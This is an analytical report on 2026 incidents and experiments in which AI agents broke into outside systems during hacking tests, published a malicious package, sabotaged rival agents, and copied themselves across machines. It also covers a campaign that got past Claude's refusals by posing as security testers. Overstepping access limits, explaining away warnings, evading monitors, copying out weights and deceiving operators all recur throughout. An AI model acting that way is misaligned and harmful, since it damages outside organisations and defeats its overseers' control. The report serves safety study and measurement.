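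Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent. With so few runs, chance could easily have made the figure higher or lower. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, 10/122; n is the number of runs; and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. This gives a range of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent.

Even that range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Sol had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

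The overall rate also hides a large difference between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, while Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no recorded unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. The total of 19 actions is even less informative than the overall rate, since most of them were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5.

None of these rates applies to released products. AISI had told the agents to hack a target and had not told them to leave other systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. The agents also lacked the real-time filters that, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, come with the company's released models. AISI could not say how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

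### A model that did better in one test and worse in another

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations and reported on 28 September that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people then install.

Astra looked better in OpenAI's own testing, which simulated 54,218 internal tasks for Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

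Both results can be right, because everyday coding rarely gives an agent a reason to attack anyone's supply chain. A model may behave better across thousands of ordinary tasks and still be more dangerous in the rare situation where an attack would help. OpenAI's figures work out to about one flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra, but they are a poor guide to what it would do in a situation like the one AISI simulated. A misbehaviour rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks it was measured on.

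A low rate can also produce many incidents. At OpenAI's rate, ten million coding tasks would lead to around 6,300 flags, although most might never affect an outside organisation. The true number could be higher because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model's awareness of being tested limits what its evaluations can show.

### Real organisations that test agents reached

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In August it found another such run, from January.

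All seven runs were hacking exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. OpenAI disclosed a similar case from Irregular's tests. The table below covers these incidents and the AISI runs.

| Agent | What it had been told | What it took the target for | Harm | Who noticed |
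|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Find a flag; no internet access | Part of the exercise | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's details | Anthropic, in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Find a flag; no internet access | A real company that was part of the exercise | Copied user data; one run deleted an account | Anthropic, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Find a flag; no internet access | A simulation | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; entered a security company's database | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic found the run in July |
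| Anthropic research model | Find a flag; no internet access | A replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Broke into one company's systems and downloaded files | Anthropic, in July |
| OpenAI model | Find hidden information; no internet access | Part of the exercise | Broke into a website and used stolen credentials to operate it | Irregular, in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | Attack a practice network; internet access allowed | Unclear | None found | AISI's security team |
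| GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Attack a practice network; internet access allowed | Unclear | None found | AISI's security team |

Programmers install most Python software from PyPI, a public registry. Mythos 5 had read that the fictional company's staff would install a package that did not yet exist, so it published a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register one. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems were affected. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to inspect them.

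Five of the seven cases come from one supplier's test environments, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Different companies' models ran into the same kind of fault. There may also be cases that nobody has found. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The agents used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, so they did not need the skill of those that attacked Hugging Face.

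### Misconfigured tests or misaligned agents

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It argued that the models could reasonably treat real companies as part of the exercise because they had been told that everything was simulated.

The early version of Opus 4.6 fits that explanation best. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up because the task was now impossible. The command to give up failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried seven more times and searched for other machines between attempts.

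Anthropic's research model also needed a way to end a broken task. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model began searching the internet for the missing machine. Anthropic later replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Test designers could add such an instruction with very little effort.

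In September, though, Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier explanation. That explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and experiments on Mythos 5 gave Anthropic reason to doubt those statements. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the output from the PyPI run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions.

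The researchers then replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays.

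Reminders also became less effective within a few turns. When researchers told Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had included it because its name matched the fictional target's. Further proof made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Clear instructions might well have prevented this attack, although a careful agent would have asked who had given permission.

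Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The term fits agents that pursued their assigned goal by means their operators did not want. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task, and no coordination between agents in its four cases.

The comparison between models is the best argument that configuration was only part of the problem. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that had no solution within the rules, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. If the faulty task fully explained the harmful actions, the models should have behaved much more alike.

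Training probably accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic left out some exercises that would have rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting a legitimate obstacle, because early evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

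The simulated rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, the model had also said, correctly, that its environment was simulated. Such harm is a weaker sign of danger than an attack on a target the model believes to be real, but the original Mythos 5 run illustrates how easily a model can mistake the real internet for a simulation.

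Misalignment is therefore the better explanation for the PyPI attack, and misconfiguration for much of what Opus 4.6 did. Testing companies can fix a faulty environment once, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. But a model that tends to explain away warnings keeps that tendency wherever it runs, so it could cause further incidents outside testing.

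Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models, but its second account was harsher than its first. The company has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

### Incidents without a denominator

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR began the list for a study of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

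Nobody can calculate a rate from the 44 cases because the number of runs they came from is unknown. The rate would be about one in 230 if there were 10,000 runs, and about one in 2.3 million if there were 100 million.

The way METR gathered the cases makes it even harder to estimate how often such attacks happen. Eighteen came from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting. Two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour, and a company that published nothing would add no cases to this group.

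The list also covers more than attacks on outsiders. An agent can qualify by faking a result for its own user, without touching anyone else's computer. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and five involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. METR judged that a rogue operation able to survive a determined attempt to shut it down was well beyond what the agents had shown they could do. That judgment is more relevant to Amodei's warning than the number of incidents, because the botnet he warned of would have to be persistent. However, the list predates the July attacks.

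Dividing the number of attacks Anthropic found by the number of runs it searched gives a misleadingly low rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used software to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and had Claude review those. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, but the rate fell because the wider search added an enormous number of runs in which an attack was unlikely or impossible, not because the agents were any safer.

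Attack rates would be more useful if they were calculated only from runs in which an agent had a hard task, a route to outside systems and no effective filter. AISI's 122 runs come close to meeting those conditions, which is one reason AISI's rate is thousands of times higher than the rates from Anthropic's searches.

The number of attacks is uncertain too, because companies can count only the ones they detect. Anthropic found that one of its regular monitors would probably have missed the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A company that relied on such a monitor could report a low rate of attacks while missing its most serious one.

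The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Better logs would make incident counts more reliable. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need companies to publish how many comparable runs ended without an incident.

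### Agents that attack each other

Agents can also attack one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Researchers asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model they tested.

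All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.8 agent planned to make its script look like a system health monitor. Some of the malware could copy itself, but the copies were ordinary code with no AI model inside.

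How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Agents that reached one often removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others, or never settled. But Mythos 5 also behaved worst in the hacking tests, so a model's good conduct towards other agents does not guarantee the same towards outsiders.

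Users did not always get what they had asked for when agents agreed to a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In some other runs, an agent locked out its rivals before the three agreed to a truce.

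The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran one model too, but they had similar tasks and a message board. Copies of a model evidently do not cooperate just because they are copies. Two AI swarms with different aims might fight over the same hijacked devices, as rival Mirai botnets did. That could slow both swarms, but the devices' owners would still be harmed.

Agents can disrupt each other's work even when they aren't in conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, which is close to an accidental denial-of-service attack.

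Cooperation can still help. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as much text and were free to search more of the code. In the code that both searched, the two sets of agents found about the same number of flaws for a given amount of text.

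## Experiments in which AI models copy themselves to other machines

The self-copying malware that Anthropic's quarrelling agents wrote contained no AI model. A lasting AI botnet would need models that keep running while defenders try to remove them. Between May and October 2026, three research groups published experiments on whether a model can do this by copying itself to other machines.

### Copying the weights or only the agent

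A weight-based replicator copies the model's weights to the new machine, or downloads them again, and runs the model there. An API-based replicator copies only its instructions, an access key, and the small program that runs the agent's loop. Every copy then calls the same hosted model through its API, the connection programs use to send it requests.

API-based replicators are much easier to move. The essay *personality self replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a project that would let agents run on systems no human directly controls. It describes Moltbunker as a probable cryptocurrency scam, but says a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

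However, Rob Lee's "leash" still applies to an AI agent that copies itself but relies on a model through an API. Its copies would have to keep stealing new keys as the company hosting the model cancelled the old ones. Nobody can cancel a file of weights this way, which is why most of the experiments involve copying weights.

### Early claims, and tests of the separate steps

Pan and colleagues began claiming in late 2024 that AI models could replicate themselves without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts in their 2025 experiment. But Pan's team had given the agent direct access to the target. Any program can copy files wherever it has permission to write, whereas a worm has to get into machines whose owners want to keep it out. The experiment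 showed that a model could install and start a copy of itself, which takes some skill, but not that it could spread to machines it hadn't been given access to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the steps separately: obtaining computing power, getting the weights, installing them and keeping access to the machine. AISI found that models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. Air and colleagues cite a later AISI report in which success on replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

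A model that does well on each step can still fail at the whole sequence. If four steps each succeed 60 per cent of the time and any failure ruins the attempt, 13 per cent of attempts succeed. AISI does not claim that a model passing every separate task could replicate from start to finish.

### Palisade's experiment

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a second machine, find login details there, copy over a model and the program for running it as an agent, and start the model. They counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests.

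The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the work | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

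OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never left a working copy, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33 per cent of attempts. Claude's improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be due to chance, as the Wilson confidence intervals for the success rate are about 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6.

Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, so Claude's later gains came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights across. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but rarely got the copy to answer, and Opus 4.6 could do both. The jump from 6 to 81 per cent is therefore evidence that the models got better at installing software on a captured server, but it is almost no evidence of how they would do against a well-defended one.

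Claude was also copying another model, not itself, in the attempts behind the 81 per cent figure. Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights the researchers had placed on the first machine, while each Qwen model copied its own weights. The model that Opus 4.6 left behind succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts.

Some of the success rates would be much lower if refusals counted as failures. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, so its rate would fall from 33 to 15 per cent, and Qwen3.5-122B's would fall from 19 to 7 per cent. But the higher figures are a better guide to what an attacker could do, because rewording the request often got past Qwen's refusals and an attacker could retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

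### Three copies in a row

A worm also needs its copies to make further copies. When Air and colleagues set copies of Qwen3.5-122B to attack new targets, 9 per cent of attempts at the second step and 6 per cent at the third produced another working copy. At 9 per cent, a copy would have to attack about 11 targets to produce one working copy on average. It could do that with enough suitable targets and enough time before somebody removed it.

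In a separate run, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to one in Finland, and the next spread to one in India. Each target had a different weakness, and nobody intervened after the instruction. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and the last was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

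If every copy made another every 54 minutes, the number of copies would double faster than Mirai infections did at first. That would require a constant supply of machines like those in the experiment, each with a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few internet-facing servers have suitable chips. They think the main obstacle to spreading outside a laboratory is probably finding servers that have these chips and that a model can break into.

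They had removed that obstacle by telling the agent which machine to attack. They had also planted one simple weakness in each target, left out the defences a company would normally have, and stored the login details where real websites rarely keep them. The experiment is good evidence that an open-weight model can copy itself repeatedly once it finds an easy target with the right hardware. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, considered the trajectory the new part.

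The researchers had also told the agents to replicate, so the experiment tested whether they could do it, not whether they would try without being told. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. But Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials. Greenblatt's team had trained the model on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent. In another study, more than half of the tested models attempted to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

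AI companies now give the ability to self-replicate less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic treated it as a trigger for stronger protections until 2026, and under OpenAI's rules it can no longer delay a release.

### A worm that runs on its victims' processors

A month after Palisade's paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that partly gets around the shortage of suitable machines. It runs its model on captured computers with powerful enough graphics chips. Weaker devices, such as cameras, carry only a light agent that sends questions to one of those computers. The worm appears to be the prototype virus that Jack Clark described in his newsletter.

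*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports 15 week-long runs of a worm driven by an AI model on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chains of copies had seven generations. The worm also read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training data ended.

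Guan and colleagues report that the worm reached half the network in about five days. It started from a single machine, so the number of infected machines doubled about four times, or about once every 30 hours. It spread much more slowly than ordinary worms because each target required hundreds of calls to the model.

The network also had no internal barriers, which is the worst case for a defender. The researchers say even basic barriers would have greatly limited the spread. They gave the worm no way to hide, and it left signs that security software could look for. It did not find unknown flaws, so a fully updated and correctly configured machine would probably have kept it out. But many real networks have old flaws and reused passwords, and an attacker could add tools for hiding the worm.

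John Thickstun had asked for theoretical evidence of replication. Palisade's experiment and this worm go further than that, although both ran on machines the researchers had provided.

### Anthropic's three tests

Graphics chips powerful enough for these models are still much less common than cheap televisions and cameras. Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, considered whether a replicator could run on such household devices. Their post, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, combines results from several separate tests.

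For one test, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and ran Google's Gemma 4 26B on them. Its 26 billion weights were too many for one box, so each box held a part of the model and passed its results to the next. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second in total. The researchers had bought and connected the boxes themselves, so the model did not break into them or copy itself onto them.

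Another test measured whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists a small Nvidia computer, Apple Macs, a gaming PC and specialised data-centre chips among the hardware tested. Unlike Mirai, a worm that could adapt in this way would not need a person to prepare a version for each kind of device. According to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), a Czech report, Qwen's success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation could leave notes for the next. But setting up a model does not involve breaking into a machine or spreading to another.

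The most complete test used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. An agent running GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, started on one device and had to spread to the others. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left the same entrance open on every device, without a password.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model that could not have continued the spread alone. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The others had a way to query a larger model for help but could not use it effectively.

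Therefore, none of Anthropic's tests shows a small model spreading by itself. The model that could spread was much too large for the devices it reached. Models small enough to fit on such devices could not reliably complete the process, either alone or in groups.

Qwen3.6-27B is also a fairly small model, and it copied itself three times in a row in Palisade's experiment, but under easier conditions. Palisade's agents had one target at a time, and each target machine had a powerful chip. The agents could also hand the installation over to a second agent with an empty context window, so they were less likely to run out of context. The table compares the cases in which an agent installed a model on another machine.

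| Agent | Where its own model ran | What it installed | Hardware it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Palisade | Its provider's servers | Qwen3.5-122B | A server with data-centre chips |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Palisade | Each captured server in turn | Itself | Servers with one data-centre chip each |
| Toronto worm | Captured machines with suitable chips | Itself, or a light agent on weaker devices | A mixed test network |
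| GLM-5.2, Anthropic | A separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Simulated Android devices |

### How slow a worm on TV boxes would be

Anthropic estimated that Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours on such boxes to set up a model on one new host. At 0.39 tokens per second, that is enough time to generate roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. Ordinary malware can start within seconds on a device it was written for.

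Memory is less of an obstacle than speed. Gemma's 26 billion weights take 13 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, or about 0.9 gigabytes on each of 15 boxes. At two bytes per weight, each box would need about 3.5 gigabytes. Volný says the boxes each had 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed version would fit on most of them, with some room for the operating system. GLM-5.2 compressed the same way would fill the entire memory of 93 four-gigabyte boxes.

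Tom's Hardware argues that moving such large files would make the activity very easy to detect. That claim is probably too confident, because 0.9 gigabytes is less than many households use to stream one film. Constant traffic between TV boxes in unrelated homes would be more suspicious. The traffic would also be slower than in Anthropic's test, where all the boxes were on one local network.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to double in a matter of days. If it doubled every three days, one group of 15 boxes would need 17 doublings, or 51 days, to become about 133,000 groups. Mirai's initial rate of one doubling every 75 minutes would give 17 doublings in 21 hours, but Mirai slowed down long before then.

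This slow growth would make ordinary defences more effective. In the growth formula from the section on botnets, a doubling time of three days with no removals means that b is about 0.23 per day. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* cites Anthropic's figures from the clean-up of Mirai. When internet providers quarantined infected homes and notified the owners, 92 per cent of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent without notification. If infections were removed at a steady rate, r would be about 0.18 per day with notification and 0.10 without.

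With the better clean-up, the replicator would still grow, but it would double only about every 14 days. If it had taken six days to double without removals, the same clean-up would make it shrink. Mirai initially spread so fast that neither clean-up rate would have made much difference. However, an AI replicator might get back into cleaned devices by another route, which would make r lower than these figures suggest.

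A model split over 15 machines is also fragile. If each machine has a 5 per cent chance of going offline on a given day, the chance that all 15 stay online for three days is only about 10 per cent. A replicator could store spare copies of each part of the model, but it would then need more machines.

Anthropic also calculated that a fleet of two million devices, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, with the combined power of roughly 40 H100 data-centre chips. Renting 40 such chips costs about $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. The fleet would write around 52,000 tokens per second. At that rate, it would need 29 days to write as much as OpenAI's mathematics swarm wrote about Navier–Stokes, and it would be using a much weaker model.

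An attacker who mainly wanted computing power would therefore do better to rent it. The fleet's advantage is that no single company could switch it off. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time even at the fastest set-up speed. A growing number of agents would share that work, so it would not necessarily take thousands of calendar years.

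Gaming PCs may be a more serious worry than televisions. A 27-billion-weight model at half a byte per weight takes up 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one high-end graphics card. At a plausible 30 tokens per second, the card could generate 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in one to two hours instead of several days. But there are fewer gaming PCs than neglected TV boxes, and they are harder to break into because most receive regular security updates.

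### Objections and replies

Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, said that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make", according to Global News. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, called the work interesting engineering, but not evidence of AI worms spreading through the real world, in a post that Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026) reproduces. Townhall, a conservative outlet, went further and argued that Anthropic had combined two tests with no meaningful connection.

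The tests are related because a replicator would need to run on weak hardware and move between devices. But the GLM-5.2 and TV-box results cannot be combined, because no single model achieved both. Shwartz Ziv describes the tests accurately, although Meta competes with Anthropic, which gives him a reason to play down Anthropic's claims.

Zhou and Freeman disclosed most of these limits themselves. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes the post as calling the test with open entrances an "upper bound on real-world success". NDTV quotes the researchers as saying that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist. Freeman was less careful on X, where he wrote that replicators were coming "whatever we do", a claim the experiments do not support.

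Volný notes that some cheap Android boxes leave the factory with the same entrance open as in the experiment, and that Kimwolf exploited such boxes. GLM-5.2 would probably succeed much less often on typical household devices, but Kimwolf's size suggests that poorly protected boxes are common.

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech has studied computer worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. He expects self-replicating models to appear, but in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he said that calling Anthropic's system self-replicating was "somewhat of a misnomer". A worm puts a full copy of itself on each machine, whereas Anthropic had split one model across many machines. He thinks a real AI botnet would more likely install a small program on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

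Bailey's botnet is close to what Guan and colleagues had already built. Defenders could weaken such a botnet by finding the relatively few machines that run its models. Those machines might be much harder to find than the command servers of an ordinary botnet, because a worm could keep moving its models to newly captured machines.

Bailey also doubts that AI would let botnets do anything new. He said AI might take over preparing malware for each kind of device and so "change the economics between attackers and defenders", but he did not think Anthropic had convincingly shown this. The test's eight hardware types are some evidence that AI can do this, but the test covered only the step after a break-in.

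Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considered the scenario reasonable to study after the summer's incidents but warned against treating it as a prediction, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). "It's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed," she said of the likelihood.

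Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives, as they had after Amodei's essay. Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic was building a case for restricting open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese competitors, although Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that Anthropic was more likely motivated by worry about reckless rivals than by marketing. Because of his work for AI laboratories, Canal is not completely independent either.

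### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman thought that small weight-based replicators might be possible soon afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, the forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for general ability. Anthropic took GLM-5.2's score as the target and estimated when a model of about 30 billion weights would reach it.

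This is a reasonable way to make a rough forecast, but it assumes that two models with the same general score are equally good at replication. Palisade's results give some reason to doubt this, since Qwen3.6-35B took control of its target more often than Qwen3.6-27B did but left a working copy less than half as often. GLM-5.2 was also the only open-weight model in Anthropic's test to complete the sequence unaided, so the minimum score needed is poorly known. It could be somewhat below GLM-5.2's, which would bring the date forward. A small model might also need a higher score, because it has less memory to work with and runs much more slowly.

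Palisade's comparison of two models of the same size also shows improvement. Qwen3.5-35B took full control of its target in 36 per cent of attempts, while its successor did so in 81 per cent. The rise in working copies, from none of 25 attempts to four of 31, could be due to chance. Small models are clearly getting better at parts of the task, but there are too few results to predict a date.

Canal would have expected to start worrying seriously in the summer of 2027, about half a year after Anthropic's date. He told Engadget that Anthropic might know more than he did about current research. The two dates are not fully independent, because both come from judgements about the same rapid progress.

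Researchers could easily test part of the forecast by giving a new model of 30 billion weights or fewer the same eight devices, with no larger model to help it, and counting how many it reached. A success would confirm that small models had caught up with GLM-5.2 on this task. To show that a household replicator was possible, the model would also have to get into real devices whose owners had not left them open, run on those devices and make copies faster than people removed them.

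## Hackers who direct AI agents

A model that copies itself still needs machines it can break into and a goal that leads it to attack them. A hacker who directs AI agents can supply the goal, choose the targets and pay for the computing. Hackers have worked this way since at least September 2025, when Anthropic caught a group using its software-writing agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies.

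### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

The hackers had built a program that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Claude is trained to refuse harmful requests, but this deception got around that training for long enough to let the hackers start the campaign. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them.

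Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved important steps such as moving from scanning to attacking and using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes.

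Based on those times, people accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the hours. Anthropic's overall estimate is higher, at 10 to 20 per cent of the effort, perhaps because it includes setting up each attack. The company inferred the split from the pace and volume of requests. People made the most important decisions, but Anthropic did not explain how it weighed a short decision against hours of scanning.

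They also had to check the results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*, Smith (2025) took this to mean that such an attack was probably still "a pipe dream". Eight months later, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. Software can also do some of the checking, such as testing whether a stolen password works. By 2026, another group of hackers had a workflow that retested its agents' findings to confirm that they gave working access.

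### What outsiders could check

Security companies usually publish traces of an attack, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own records. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* criticises the 2025 report for containing no such traces. Commenters on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) discussed a blog post that made the same criticism, and one commenter said some people considered the report marketing hype.

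Another reader replied that GTG-1002 had relied overwhelmingly on freely available testing tools. This is only a partial answer. Fingerprints of common tools would have flagged many innocent users, but the addresses of the hackers' servers could have helped a company find out whether it was among the 30 targets. Even a full list of fingerprints and addresses would not have confirmed the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because only Anthropic had the records needed to calculate it.

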